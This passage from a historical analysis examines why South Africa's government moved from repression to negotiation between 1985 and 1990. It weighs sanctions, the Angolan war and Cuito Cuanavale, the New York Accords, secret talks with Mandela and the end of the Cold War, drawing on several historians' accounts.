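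Companies also had mixed motives for leaving. According to Coulibaly, 350 to 400 American firms had direct investments in South Africa at the start of 1984. Seven left that year, 39 in 1985 and 40 in 1986, and by mid-1988 only 136 remained. Hirsch notes that foreign firms had begun to withdraw before the sanctions campaign revived in late 1984, which suggests that poor profits were already driving some of them out.

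Much of the financial pressure therefore began with the uprising. Unrest made loans to South Africa riskier and gave campaigners abroad a cause, and both made banks less willing to lend. Government sanctions then made it harder for lenders to return. *The great trek back to market* (Evans, 1991) reports that South African borrowers were almost totally excluded from international capital markets from 1986 to 1989.

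Some foreign money still reached South Africa. Swiss and German banks renewed old loans and discreetly made a few new ones, and South African public corporations drew R817 million from abroad in 1987. The American Act also exempted trade credits, the loans that paid for most of South Africa's imports and exports. Western governments never cut the country off from international trade and payment systems, which a senior South African finance official said would have put it "on a barter system overnight".

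South African officials had expected to cope with trade sanctions, as Rhodesia had, and had already built an arms industry and plants to make oil from coal. They were less prepared for a loss of credit. In September 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Suspends Debt Repayments* quoted a government adviser as saying "now we know how easily we can be pushed".

### What sanctions cost

F. W. de Klerk, who succeeded Botha as president in 1989, gave two figures that seem to conflict. One comes from his London speech *Five lessons we should never forget* (de Klerk, 2011), and the other from an interview about a year earlier that Hamill quotes. The table lists both with du Plessis's ceiling and other estimates. Coulibaly cites the estimates from the IMF and Trust Bank, a South African commercial bank. Hamill cites the one from the Shipping Research Bureau, which monitored the oil embargo.

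| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| De Klerk, speech | The economy grew by 2.7% a year from April 1986 to February 1989 |
| De Klerk, interview | Sanctions probably cost 1.5 percentage points of growth a year |
| Du Plessis | The economy could grow by at most about 2% a year |
| Coulibaly | Growth in output per worker fell from 2.2% a year before 1985 to 0.8% in 1985–93 |
| IMF | South Africa lost $8 billion of foreign investment in 1985–91, or 3% of its GDP over the period |
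| Trust Bank | South Africa lost nearly $14 billion of loans and direct investment in 1985–90 |
| Shipping Research Bureau | Evading the oil embargo cost about $2 billion a year in 1989 |

De Klerk's two statements can both be true, because an economy can grow by 2.7 per cent a year and still grow 1.5 points more slowly than it otherwise would have. But the period he chose for the first figure is flattering, since it begins just after a quarter in which GDP fell by 1 per cent and ends before a slowdown that reduced growth to 0.5 per cent by 1990. Du Plessis was describing the growth South Africa could sustain, whereas a country coming out of recession can grow quickly for a while by using idle factories and running down its reserves.

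Coulibaly's figures show that growth fell by 1.4 points, close to de Klerk's estimate of the loss. Coulibaly also estimates that output per worker during the sanctions years averaged 9.5 per cent less than if earlier growth had continued, and investment 25.6 per cent less. But comparing growth before and after 1985 also captures the effects of unrest and weak gold prices. Coulibaly treats the embargo as a kind of natural experiment, arguing that outsiders imposed it for political reasons unrelated to the economy. That may be true of the American Act, but the banks left largely because they feared that South Africa could not repay them. The 1.4 points are better read as the effect of the whole crisis, of which government sanctions were only a part.

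The oil embargo was more clearly the work of governments, and it had been expensive long before 1985. Botha told Parliament in April 1986 that South Africa had paid R22 billion more for oil between 1973 and 1984 than it normally would have, and that at times it had only a week's supply. The Shipping Research Bureau put the embargo's cost at $2 billion a year, more than the $1.7 billion of long-term debt that fell due in 1989. Both the extra oil costs and the debt repayments used up foreign currency that the country needed for other imports.

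The costs were serious but built slowly. The US General Accounting Office's *Economic Sanctions* (1992) cites South Africa as a country that could find new suppliers and markets at a higher price. Slow growth would eventually weaken the white state, but it did not force Botha to settle in 1986.

### Why Botha chose repression

Botha could still tolerate not reaching a deal. The ANC's guerrillas posed no real military threat to the state, and since the late 1970s its leaders had put more of their effort into mass protest. White emigration exceeded immigration in 1985–86 for the first time since 1977, but only slightly, unlike in Rhodesia during the war. Under the national emergency, the security forces suppressed most of the protests for a time, and censorship kept much of the unrest off foreign television.

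Negotiating with the ANC threatened his party more immediately. Afrikaner support for the National Party had fallen from 85 per cent in 1977 to the low 60s in the early 1980s, and the Conservative Party, which the rebels of 1982 had formed, hoped to win over those who remained. In a 1987 poll, only a quarter of Afrikaners accepted even a fourth chamber of Parliament for black South Africans. Johan van der Merwe, then head of the security police, later said that opening talks with the ANC would have been electoral suicide. The party had rejected Mandela's proposal of 1960 for much the same reason.

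Botha also doubted that concessions would gain him anything. Rothchild reports that the talks with the Commonwealth Group convinced Botha's government that each concession would bring new demands, backed by the threat of sanctions. With Cuban troops still in Angola, he would have found it hard to justify to white voters any talks with a Soviet-backed movement. Cabinet members recalled that he asked whether anyone believed they could overcome the crisis without having to fight, and that nobody answered.

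The ANC might also have refused a deal. Giliomee argues that its exiled leaders wanted to weaken the state until it had to negotiate a transfer of power, and that with Soviet support they had little reason to talk before then. Magnus Malan, Botha's defence minister, later said that the government could have negotiated in the mid-1980s but the ANC could not, though he had an interest in saying so. Mandela, however, used a meeting with the Commonwealth Group to appeal to a cabinet minister for direct talks, and his later secret talks with officials showed that he meant it.

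Giliomee speculates that a bold offer in 1985 would have split the ANC and might have led to a power-sharing settlement that whites could accept. Botha could have tested this by accepting the Group's concept. If the ANC had refused to suspend violence, it would have lost sympathy in the West, and Thatcher would have had a stronger case against sanctions. But if the ANC had accepted, Botha would have had to negotiate with a legal mass movement whose main demand he had already ruled out.

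Repression also brought some short-term relief from the banks. In March 1987, with the townships quieter, the banks agreed to leave most of the frozen debt in place for another three years, until June 1990, and asked for no political reforms. South Africa had to repay only about $1.5 billion of it in that period. A further $5.3 billion of long-term loans and bonds fell due between 1989 and 1991.

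## Angola and Namibia, 1987 to 1988: South Africa settles a foreign war

While P. W. Botha was refusing to negotiate with the ANC, his army was fighting in Namibia and Angola. Namibia lies between South Africa and Angola, and South Africa had ruled it since taking it from Germany in 1915. In 1966 the United Nations ended South Africa's right to govern it. The South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO) was fighting for Namibia's independence, and from the mid-1970s its guerrillas entered the country from bases in southern Angola.

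In 1978 South Africa accepted that Namibia would become independent. UN Security Council Resolution 435, passed that September, provided for an election under UN supervision and an assembly that would adopt a constitution by a two-thirds majority. But Pretoria would not accept the likely winner, SWAPO. In 1981 the foreign minister, Pik Botha, told an American official that SWAPO must not win, because South Africa would not "exchange a war on the Kunene for a war on the Orange", the rivers on Namibia's northern and southern borders. *The South African Strategic and Operational Objectives in Angola, 1987–88* (Scholtz 2010) quotes this remark from South African records. Also in 1981, Pretoria and Washington agreed on "linkage", under which South Africa would leave Namibia only if the roughly 30,000 Cuban troops left Angola.

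South Africa also armed UNITA, Jonas Savimbi's rebel movement, which was fighting Angola's Marxist government. UNITA held the south-east of Angola, which kept SWAPO out of north-eastern Namibia and left South Africa a much shorter border to guard.

An earlier deal with Angola had failed. In 1984 South Africa agreed to withdraw its troops if the Angolan government stopped SWAPO from using the area they left. SWAPO, which had not signed the agreement, kept moving south, and Angola did not restrain it.

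### The fighting around Cuito Cuanavale

In mid-1987 the Angolan army set out to destroy UNITA. According to Szabo's *Evaluating the final military phase of the Border War in South-Eastern Angola*, the attacking force had 11,400 men, 80 tanks and 62 Soviet advisers. It started from Cuito Cuanavale, a small town with an airstrip and the only bridge over the Cuito River. Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, had expected the offensive to fail and kept his troops out of it.

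P. W. Botha at first sent only a few hundred men, with orders to disguise their work as UNITA's. When that was not enough, he sent armoured units, which broke the offensive on the Lomba River by early October. They destroyed one of the four attacking brigades and reduced two others to about a third of their strength. Botha had visited the front in late September and ordered a counter-offensive to destroy the Angolan brigades east of the Cuito or drive them across it, so that they could not attack again before the end of 1988. In November the government publicly admitted that its troops had fought Cubans and Soviets, the Los Angeles Times' *Fought Cubans in Angola, S. Africa Says* reported.

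By late February 1988 the Angolans and their Cuban reinforcements held only a small area east of the river, at Tumpo, opposite the town. The South Africans attacked it three times, on 25 February, 1 March and 23 March. Each time minefields stopped their tanks, and guns on the higher western bank shelled them before they could get close. Szabo writes that the third failure convinced South Africa's leaders that taking Tumpo would require far more troops and cause many casualties, neither of which they were willing to accept. South Africa never had more than about 3,000 soldiers in the campaign.

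A South African general quoted by Szabo counted 4,085 Angolan and Cuban dead and 47 South African dead. Pik Botha, in his 2008 interview with Onslow, put the figures at 4,785 and 31. Both counts come from the South African side, and the ratio is misleading because South Africa kept its own deaths low partly by relying on its ally UNITA, which supplied most of the infantry and lost about 3,000 fighters.

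### The arms embargo and the air war

The UN had banned arms sales to South Africa in 1977. Szabo (2024) shows in *South African Responses to New Soviet Air Defence Systems in Angola* that South Africa had a licence to build up to 100 French Mirage F1 fighters, but the licence lapsed under the embargo and the air force acquired only 48. A decade after the ban, it could not replace any that it lost.

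Angola was receiving Soviet MiG-23s, whose missiles could hit an aircraft head-on. South African pilots had to get behind a MiG to fire their heat-seeking missiles, which tended to explode too early, in the MiG's exhaust. In September 1987 two missiles failed this way, and in another encounter a MiG damaged a South African Mirage so badly that it crash-landed. As the fighting moved north towards Cuito Cuanavale, distance also favoured the Angolan side. MiGs could reach the battlefield in 11 minutes from their base at Menongue, while Mirages needed 45 minutes from northern Namibia.

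The South Africans adapted by flying very low, climbing briefly to throw their bombs at a target seven or eight kilometres away, and diving back below radar cover. This tactic protected aircraft, but the bombing was inaccurate. Dick Lord, who had commanded South African air operations from Namibia, wrote that early 1988 was the only time in the war when the Angolans controlled the air. In October 1988, after the fighting had ended, South Africa received 50 missiles that could hit an aircraft head-on.

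Hamill argues that the embargo raised casualties on the ground and led Pretoria to reconsider its position in Angola and Namibia. Scholtz answers that the loss of air superiority did not decisively affect the ground campaign. He may be right about 1987, when the army won on the Lomba without controlling the sky. But at Tumpo, MiGs overhead kept South Africa's best artillery from firing back at the guns that were stopping its tanks. A longer war would also have used up aircraft that South Africa could not replace. In 1989 the CIA judged it highly unlikely that South African industry, without reliable foreign suppliers of key parts, could build the aircraft and missiles needed to defeat a larger modern force.

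### The Cuban advance

Castro decided on 15 November 1987 to send his best pilots, tanks and air defences to Angola. Some of the reinforcements helped to hold Cuito Cuanavale, while a larger force marched through south-western Angola towards Namibia. Castro later compared the plan to a boxer blocking with his left hand and striking with his right. Chester Crocker, who mediated the talks as US assistant secretary of state for Africa, says in *Like scorpions in a bottle* (2023) that Castro doubled Cuban strength in Angola from 25,000 to 50,000. The Heritage Foundation's *Angola at the Crossroads* gives a similar total of at least 52,000 but an increase of only about 15,000.

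In June 1988 an American official told the South Africans that 8,000 to 10,000 Cubans were near the border, along with 5,000 to 10,000 SWAPO fighters, and that they looked like "an offensive force looking for a fight". South Africa could no longer attack SWAPO in that part of Angola without also fighting Cubans. Most of its heavy units had been far to the east, at Tumpo, and there was little more than lightly armed infantry in northern Namibia. Pretoria called up an armoured division.

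On 26 June the two armies clashed inside Angola. The next day Cuban aircraft bombed South African positions at the Calueque dam, 11 kilometres from the border, and killed 12 soldiers.

Scholtz writes that Cuba never seriously planned to invade Namibia, and South African military intelligence thought an invasion unlikely. But the Cubans avoided confirming this. When Crocker asked Jorge Risquet, their chief negotiator, whether the troops would stop at the border, Risquet said he wanted neither to threaten nor to reassure him, and that only an agreement on Namibia's independence could guarantee it. The historian Piero Gleijeses quotes the exchange from Cuban records in the Mail & Guardian's *Cuito Cuanavale revisited* (2007).

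### Defeat, draw or limited success

Nelson Mandela told a Cuban audience in 1991 that Cuito Cuanavale had been a "decisive defeat of the racist army" (quoted in The Conversation's *It's 30 years since Cuito Cuanavale*). Campbell's 1989 *Military defeat of the South Africans in Angola* had already credited the New York settlement to such a defeat. Gleijeses makes the fullest case for this view. The town held, and Cuba won control of the air. In March 1988 South Africa was still offering only to withdraw its troops from Angola into Namibia, but it later gave up Namibia as well.

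South Africa's generals said that they had won. TimesLIVE's *The battle for Africa* (2012) reports that their chief, Jannie Geldenhuys, claimed the Cubans avoided outright defeat by "kicking the ball into touch". Scholtz's version is more careful. He searched the army's orders for a plan to take the town and found that commanders had considered it and rejected it, unless the town fell with little fighting. He concludes that the army largely achieved what it was ordered to do but failed to clear the east bank. The Angolans did not attack UNITA again until 1990.

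Szabo calls Tumpo a stalemate. In a later article, *The Standard of Research on the Battle of Cuito Cuanavale, 1987–1988*, Scholtz (2011) also describes the war as a draw between South Africa and Cuba, though he thinks the Angolan government lost badly. The military historian David Katz, quoted in Business Day's *Finding the roots of the Battle of Cuito Cuanavale* (2023), says every side can claim to have won.

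Part of the disagreement comes from the archives, since Scholtz relied on South African documents and Gleijeses on Cuban and American ones. Scholtz's evidence makes it hard to maintain that the Cubans saved the town from an army determined to capture it. South African guns also kept shelling Cuito Cuanavale after March 1988, as a later Mail & Guardian article points out, which suggests the army had not been routed. But three South African attacks on Tumpo had failed, and by June South Africa faced a stronger enemy on a front it had left almost undefended. "Draw" is the best description of the fighting. The more important change for bargaining was that South Africa could no longer fight the war with limited losses and resources, and the war might spread into Namibia.

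### The New York Accords

Cuba also wanted to leave Angola. The war was unpopular at home, and in late 1987 a Cuban deputy foreign minister told an American diplomat that a settlement would let his country end a very heavy commitment honourably. The war was now close to a mutually hurting stalemate.

Delegations from Angola, Cuba, South Africa and the United States met in Cairo on 24 and 25 June 1988. Risquet told the South Africans that they would not win at the table what they had failed to win on the battlefield. Pik Botha recalled replying to him in the hotel bar that both sides could win. Castro could say that he had freed Namibia, and Botha could tell white voters that the Cubans were leaving Angola.

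Each side then made a large concession. On 11 July a new chief Cuban delegate, Carlos Aldana, accepted linkage, which Cuba had rejected for years. On 22 July South Africa agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola by 1 September in return for a ceasefire, and the last of them left on 30 August. Gleijeses stresses that they left before the parties had begun to discuss a timetable for the Cuban withdrawal, while Scholtz stresses that Cuba had accepted linkage eleven days before South Africa agreed to leave. South Africa took only a limited risk by leaving Angola first, because it still held Namibia and could keep it if the Cubans stayed.

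The timetable took months to negotiate. In early November the talks nearly collapsed, and South Africa was massing troops on the border. Brittain (1988) reports in *Cuba and Southern Africa* that significant Cuban and Angolan concessions revived the talks. The parties signed at the UN in New York on 22 December.

| Party | What it gave up | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Its military presence in Angola and its rule over Namibia | The departure of all Cuban troops from Angola |
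| Cuba | Its forces in Angola, in stages until July 1991 | Namibian independence and an honourable way out of the war |
| Angola | Cuban protection | The departure of South African troops from Angola and Namibia |

UNITA and SWAPO did not sign, and Angola's civil war went on.

The United States and the Soviet Union played unequal parts in the settlement. Crocker mediated, and by his account spent most of seven years getting linkage accepted. When the Security Council told South Africa in late 1987 to leave Angola, Washington protected it from sanctions. The Soviet Union supplied the Angolan and Cuban forces, so its support for the American plan left them less reason to hold out for a military victory. A Soviet deputy foreign minister attended the talks as a silent observer. At Washington's request, Moscow agreed to restrain the Cuban air force if South Africa did not bomb Cuban ground troops,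 but this did not prevent the attack on Calueque.

Du Preez (1994), in *The Impact of the End of the Cold War on Transition*, traces this cooperation to a bargain at the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, in which the Soviet Union gave up its ambitions in Africa. That date looks too early, since Soviet advisers and weapons supported the Angolan offensive the following year. The failure of that offensive probably did more to turn Moscow towards a settlement.

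Namibia became independent under essentially the plan that South Africa had accepted in 1978. By delaying for ten years, South Africa had gained a Cuban withdrawal, which the plan did not include. But it had fought for another decade, and many of the Cuban troops who were now to leave had arrived only because of its counter-offensive.

### The lessons Pretoria drew

South Africa's leaders first learned that they would lose more than they could gain by fighting on. Du Preez argues that the fighting at Cuito Cuanavale destroyed the belief that the army was invincible and strengthened officials who favoured diplomacy. Crocker adds that sending white conscripts to Angola had become very controversial at home. Pik Botha denied that South Africa had lost, but he said the war had to end before the government could talk to the ANC. Foreign credit had been scarce since the debt crisis of 1985, which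 made a long war harder to pay for.

They also learned that their enemies could keep an agreement. In his 2011 speech, de Klerk said that the talks and the successful transition in Namibia "reassured the government that it could secure its core interests" by negotiating with its opponents. He was explaining his own decisions two decades later, but Andreas Velthuizen, a former South African officer, had reached much the same conclusion in a thesis completed in 1991, which Scholtz summarises.

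The agreement nearly broke down on 1 April 1989, the day the UN plan took effect. By Pik Botha's account, about 2,000 SWAPO fighters crossed into Namibia while South African troops were confined to barracks. Margaret Thatcher, who was visiting, warned him that Britain would not support him if he released the troops without UN approval. He got an ambiguous answer from the UN representative, took it as consent and sent the troops out. Within days Cuba and Angola joined South Africa in condemning the incursion and demanding that SWAPO go back north. Angola had let SWAPO ignore a similar deal in 1984, but this time doing so would have put Angola and Cuba's own settlement at risk.

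SWAPO won the election that November but fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed to write the constitution alone. Pretoria accepted the result, although it had spent years fighting to prevent a SWAPO government. De Klerk's "core interests" were therefore narrower than the ones Pik Botha had described in 1981. With the Cubans leaving and Moscow losing interest, South Africa had less to fear from SWAPO in power.

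### How far the precedent applied at home

In Angola, each side could count the soldiers the other withdrew and stop its own withdrawal if the numbers fell short. Crocker recalls that the negotiators spent 15 months settling how many troops would move each month. The South African government and the ANC could not trade staged withdrawals in this way. ANC members were South Africans and had nowhere to withdraw to, and the government could not easily take back the vote once granted.

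South Africa also kept its army and its own government after leaving Namibia, so it could respond when SWAPO crossed the border. A settlement at home would eventually put the army and police under a government that black voters had chosen. Whites would then depend on their former opponents to respect constitutional guarantees, which made the commitment problem much harder than in Namibia. Cuba and Angola had helped to restrain SWAPO, but no foreign government would have comparable control over an elected ANC.

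Legalising the ANC also favoured it because, as Hamill points out, this moved the conflict from force, where the government was strongest, to elections, where the ANC was. The Namibian election offered some reassurance, because the liberation movement that won still had to agree a constitution with other parties. But that election had not put white rule in South Africa itself at stake.

P. W. Botha accepted the Angolan settlement but did not follow that precedent at home. When he resigned as president in August 1989, the ANC was still banned and Mandela was still in prison.

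## South Africa, 1989 to 1990: de Klerk's decision and the end of the Cold War

P. W. Botha's officials had been talking secretly to Nelson Mandela for years before Botha resigned. His successor, F. W. de Klerk, lifted the ban on the ANC less than six months after taking over. During those months, the Berlin Wall fell and communist governments lost power across Eastern Europe.

### The secret talks with Mandela

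The contacts began in November 1985, three months after the Rubicon speech, according to Hamill (2020). In 1988 Botha told Niel Barnard, the head of the National Intelligence Service, to find out whether a negotiated settlement was possible. Barnard and two other senior officials met Mandela 48 times, and Barnard reported to Botha after each meeting. Giliomee explains that Botha could no longer force black South Africans into institutions his government had designed for them. Secret government polls also showed that at least 60 per cent of the population supported the ANC.

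The officials wanted to know whether Mandela was a communist and whether the ANC really wanted peace. Mandela said he was not a communist but refused to break with the Communist Party. If he deserted people who had struggled beside him for years, he asked, "what sort of ally would I be to you or to the government?" He offered his loyalty to an inconvenient ally as evidence that he would keep a bargain, which was a clever answer to the commitment problem.

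Mandela also told them that majority rule was not negotiable, but that minorities had "a legitimate interest in security". Botha's government therefore knew the minimum he would accept well before formal talks began.

Two other channels connected the government to the exiled ANC. The Conversation's *FW de Klerk made a speech 30 years ago that ended apartheid* (2020) describes meetings in Switzerland between intelligence officials and ANC leaders, including future presidents Thabo Mbeki and Jacob Zuma. Mbeki also met Afrikaner academics in Britain who had direct access to the government. Secrecy let Botha learn about the ANC's thinking without losing voters to the Conservative Party.

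Botha received Mandela in his office on 5 July 1989. By Barnard's account the meeting was cordial, and the only substantive matter they discussed was the release of one of Mandela's fellow prisoners. Barnard told Giliomee in 2015 that Botha would never have accepted majority rule, but would have proposed that the two men govern together for ten years and see how it went. Barnard thought Mandela might well have agreed. That view is hard to reconcile with what Mandela had told Barnard's team, unless majority rule was certain to follow the ten years.

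### From Botha to de Klerk

Botha had a stroke on 18 January 1989. He gave up the party leadership but stayed on as president, and de Klerk became party leader on 2 February. Hamill describes de Klerk as the most conservative of the four candidates. De Klerk had strongly advocated segregated schools and suburbs. He had also resisted or doubted reforms such as mixed sport and union rights for black workers, and the ANC expected nothing from him.

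The National Party was losing support among white voters. Giliomee, in *1989*, cites a July forecast that it would fall from 123 seats to 78, losing seats both to the Conservatives on its right and to the liberal Democratic Party. Botha resigned the next month, after a quarrel with his ministers over de Klerk's plan to visit President Kaunda of Zambia. De Klerk then led the party to victory in the election of 6 September. During the campaign he had attacked the Democratic Party for wanting to talk to the ANC.

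Hamill thinks South Africa's history would have been markedly different if Botha had stayed healthy. De Klerk faced the same Conservative rivals as Botha, but he had just won an election and had a new parliamentary term ahead of him. Because of his record, sceptical whites also trusted him to protect their interests.

De Klerk moved quickly. In September 1989 he allowed a huge protest march in Cape Town of a kind the emergency regulations had prohibited. He reduced the power of the State Security Council, through which generals and police chiefs had shaped policy under Botha. In October he released Walter Sisulu and other ANC leaders who had been in prison since the 1960s. Crowds welcomed them at a rally outside Soweto with the ANC's forbidden flags and symbols, and the police did not intervene.

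### What the intelligence services told him

In November 1989 Johan Mostert, who coordinated the intelligence services, briefed de Klerk, several ministers and the army's top command. Mostert recalls that the services had compared the country to a three-legged pot boiling over. They said that pressing down the lid no longer worked and that the pot would keep boiling until somebody reduced the fire.

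Emergency rule had calmed the townships but not ended the resistance. After the emergency restricted the United Democratic Front, activists formed the Mass Democratic Movement in 1988, which was so loosely organised that the government found it hard to act against. Its supporters held illegal marches, and many township residents went on strike or refused to pay rent. When the police broke up protests by force, they radicalised more people at home and invited more sanctions from abroad. The police commissioner warned that his men were at their limit. Mostert thought this mostly passive resistance was a greater danger than the ANC's guerrillas.

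The services also told de Klerk that the problem was rooted in South Africa's divided society and in resistance, at home and abroad, to the white minority's dominant position, rather than in communism. By this analysis, the collapse of the Soviet bloc could weaken some of the government's opponents but not remove the reason for their opposition.

De Klerk later gave a more favourable account of the emergency. In his *Submission to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission*, the body set up after 1994 to investigate abuses on all sides, he wrote that by 1988 the emergency had largely restored order and helped to create a climate for negotiations. Both accounts could be true while the emergency was in force, since Mostert thought that lifting it would risk chaos across the country.

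### The announcement of 2 February 1990

De Klerk announced his decision at the opening of Parliament in Cape Town. The official text, *Address by the State President, Mr FW de Klerk, DMS* (1990), sets out the main steps:

- The government lifted the bans on the ANC, the Pan Africanist Congress and the Communist Party, and the restrictions on 33 other organisations, including the United Democratic Front.
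- It would release people whose only crime was belonging to a banned organisation, but not those convicted of murder, terrorism or arson.
- It abolished the emergency rules on the press and on education.
- It limited detention under the emergency to six months and gave detainees the right to a lawyer and a doctor of their choice.

De Klerk also committed the government to freeing Mandela unconditionally, and Mandela walked out of prison on 11 February. The state of emergency remained in force.

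The speech took almost everyone by surprise. A file in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *South Africa* shows that on its eve British officials prepared a response expecting de Klerk to offer only modest moves. De Klerk later argued that announcing everything at once had won him the moral high ground and goodwill abroad that smaller steps would not have earned. The speech did end the prospect of new sanctions, and it left the ANC in some disarray.

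Some accounts say that de Klerk meant to free Mandela first and legalise the ANC later, but that Mandela insisted the ANC be legal by the time he was released. Mandela had already turned down six conditional offers of release. The government needed his cooperation to benefit from freeing him, so he had leverage over the terms even in prison.

De Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC without first getting it to stop fighting. Under the Commonwealth Group's 1986 proposal, the ANC would have suspended violence when the government lifted the ban. On this point the government got less in 1990 than it could have asked for four years earlier, although it kept more of its emergency powers than the Group had wanted.

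The speech promised equal rights for everyone but not majority rule. De Klerk said a new constitution must protect minorities and "national entities" as well as individuals, and he asked the Law Commission to study how other democracies did this. He hoped negotiations would lead to power-sharing.

### What the fall of communism changed

The end of the Cold War most directly affected the ANC's funds and arms. Giliomee writes that during the 1980s the ANC and the Communist Party together were consistently among the ten largest recipients of Soviet aid, out of some 80 movements. Eastern European governments had supplied military training, intelligence and propaganda facilities, and their successors had little reason to continue. The ANC had also lost its bases in Angola under the New York Accords of 1988. Soviet specialists on Africa were by now urging the ANC to take negotiations more seriously.

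Soviet aid to the ANC did not stop altogether until 1991, so in February 1990 de Klerk was acting on a forecast that the ANC would become weaker.

White fears of communism also eased. About three-quarters of the ANC's national executive belonged to the Communist Party in the mid-1980s, and de Klerk told the Truth Commission that his side had believed an ANC government would bring communist domination. Even whites who would accept a black president might refuse one who answered to Moscow. As the Soviet bloc collapsed, that danger receded, and the ANC's plans to nationalise industry looked less credible. In his speech, de Klerk called 1989 the year in which "Stalinist Communism expired" and told those who wanted it for South Africa to reconsider.

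But Pretoria had presented itself to Western governments as an ally against Soviet expansion, and Hamill points out that this argument lost its value as the Cold War wound down. The government could no longer blame Moscow for unrest at home either. The crowds that brought down Eastern European governments were also a worrying sight for a regime that most of its own people rejected. In January 1990 the foreign minister, Pik Botha, said that Eastern Europe was different because a "privileged clique" there had ruled against the wishes of the majority, a remark Hamill finds incredible.

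Western governments were already losing patience with South Africa before the Berlin Wall fell. In March 1989 Margaret Thatcher told Pik Botha in a secret meeting that unless Mandela was freed, she and the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, would find it increasingly hard to resist new sanctions. She also suggested that Britain and West Germany might provide money if the government released Mandela and brought black people into politics. Pik Botha replied that South Africa was "desperate" for outside financial help.

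The end of the Cold War therefore left both sides worse off if they failed to reach a deal. The ANC could expect less help with its armed struggle, and the government could expect less protection from sanctions. De Klerk paid most attention to the ANC's losses. But the ANC had never expected to win by force. Its leverage came mainly from its popularity at home and its ability to keep South Africa isolated abroad, and the fall of the Berlin Wall did little to reduce either.

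### The Cold War as catalyst or cause

Historians disagree about how much weight to give these events. Du Preez calls the end of the Cold War the catalyst for the National Party's decision to negotiate in 1990. The party already faced the uprising, the debt crisis and American sanctions in 1986, but she argues that it could have stayed in power for years with the army's support. In her account, the men who dominated Botha's government saw the ANC as a Soviet instrument and would not have settled with it while Moscow backed it. The Soviet retreat discredited their view and strengthened ministers and officials who already thought apartheid had failed.

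Giliomee agrees that the government was not desperate to negotiate at the end of the 1980s, and that the fall of the Berlin Wall gave de Klerk the incentive to try. Hamill gives priority to internal causes. In his view, apartheid had failed because most South Africans refused to live under it, and their uprising drove away investors and gave the sanctions campaign its momentum. By 1989, even the Afrikaner universities and churches that had once justified apartheid were discussing what should replace it.

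The political scientists Adrian Guelke and John Daniel debated the question in an academic journal in January 1996. Guelke had examined how the end of the Cold War affected the transition, and Daniel's reply challenged those who gave events in Europe "seminal importance". Daniel restates his case in *The Impact of the Cold War*, arguing that the Cold War in southern Africa was ending by October 1986, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, and that the American response to this change was the decisive factor. In his view, the fall of the Wall only sped up a process that had been under way for three years. As evidence, he notes that secret talks with the ANC began about fifteen months after Reykjavik, and that the National Intelligence Service was by then circulating a draft speech "uncannily similar" to the one de Klerk gave.

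Daniel accepts that the end of the Cold War mattered but disputes which part of it did. Du Preez also starts from Reykjavik, but Daniel supervised Du Preez's thesis, so the two should not count as independent support for that date. The date is also weakened by the fact that the government's contacts with Mandela began eleven months before the summit. If the draft speech existed, though, it is good evidence that officials had worked out most of the policy well before the Berlin Wall fell.

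The order of events supports Hamill's explanation of why the government turned to negotiation at all. Botha's officials approached Mandela soon after the uprising and the debt crisis, and de Klerk freed Sisulu weeks before the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November. Du Preez's comparison of 1986 with 1990 also cannot isolate the effect of the Cold War's end, since Botha's stroke and the Namibian settlement came between those dates. The fall of the Wall better explains how much de Klerk announced in his speech. Ministers had disagreed over whether to legalise the Communist Party, and legalising it was far easier to defend once communism was collapsing elsewhere.

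*The Winds of Change Mark II*, a 1990 brief from the South African Institute of International Affairs, takes a similar view. It credits de Klerk with recognising the "gathering forces of change from within" and observes that perestroika and glasnost, Gorbachev's policies of reform and openness, had come south.

De Klerk's own explanations mostly fit this division. In a 2011 speech in London, he said that the party was already committed to fundamental change when he became president, and that the Soviet collapse "enabled us to accelerate the process". In a 2019 interview quoted in spiked's *FW de Klerk and the destruction of apartheid* (2021), he went further, saying that he could not have made his February 1990 speech if the Berlin Wall had not come down when it did, and that sanctions had little influence on him. Yet Hamill quotes him as saying, two decades after the 1990 speech, that without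 it South Africa would soon have been completely isolated and its trade would have "ground to a halt". If de Klerk wanted to be remembered for seizing an opportunity, he had reason to play down the pressure he was under.

### De Klerk's lesson from Rhodesia

In 1987, two years before he became president, de Klerk told the British ambassador, Robin Renwick, that Rhodesia's white leaders had "left it much too late to negotiate with the real black leaders". Ian Smith had settled first with Bishop Muzorewa, who could not stop the war. Hamill reports that de Klerk often returned to this example in later years. In de Klerk's account, the Rhodesians failed to change while they were strong and had to concede too much as their position weakened.

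After the Wall fell, de Klerk and Barnard added a second argument for negotiating. Barnard reasoned that Soviet money and weapons for the ANC would decline, and that the weaker the ANC was, the better for the government to negotiate with it. De Klerk later wrote that he had immediately seen a golden opportunity. He expected the ANC to be off balance for a long while and to have to significantly modify its demand for majority rule. In 2011 he said he had known that conditions for a reasonable settlement "would never again be so favourable".

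The lesson from Rhodesia was that white power would keep shrinking, which is Toynbee's argument about a wasting asset. That is a reason to negotiate as early as possible, so by itself it cannot explain why 1990 was better than 1985. Barnard's argument gives a reason to choose 1990, because it depends on a sudden drop in the other side's strength. De Klerk also considered the ages of the ANC's leaders. He thought Mandela's generation was pragmatic and had the authority to bring its followers along, and he wanted an agreement before younger militants from the uprisings of 1976 and the 1980s replaced those leaders.

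Most of this evidence comes from people looking back. Renwick described the 1987 conversation in a 1994 interview, after the outcome was known, and de Klerk's public position in 1989 was that he would not negotiate with "perpetrators of violence". But de Klerk made part of the argument in the speech itself, where he used the failure of communism against the government's opponents and warned that there was no time left for new conditions that would delay negotiations. He probably believed he had a limited opportunity, even if he later described his plan as clearer than it was.

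His estimate of the ANC was less sound. Daniel calls it a misreading because the ANC had aimed to force negotiations ever since the government banned it in 1960, and was confident that it could never lose an election. Mandela had also given de Klerk a warning before the speech. When they first met, in December 1989, de Klerk suggested that group rights would ease minorities' concerns about majority rule. Mandela rejected this as apartheid under another name, which the ANC would not settle for after 75 years of struggle.

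Early in 1990 de Klerk tried to improve his position by finding allies. He offered cabinet posts to Zach de Beer, the leader of the Democratic Party, and Oscar Dhlomo of Inkatha, a mainly Zulu movement that rejected the ANC's armed struggle. The three parties would then have negotiated with the ANC together. De Beer refused, and Dhlomo did not tell his leader, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, about the offer.

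### Whether he had to act

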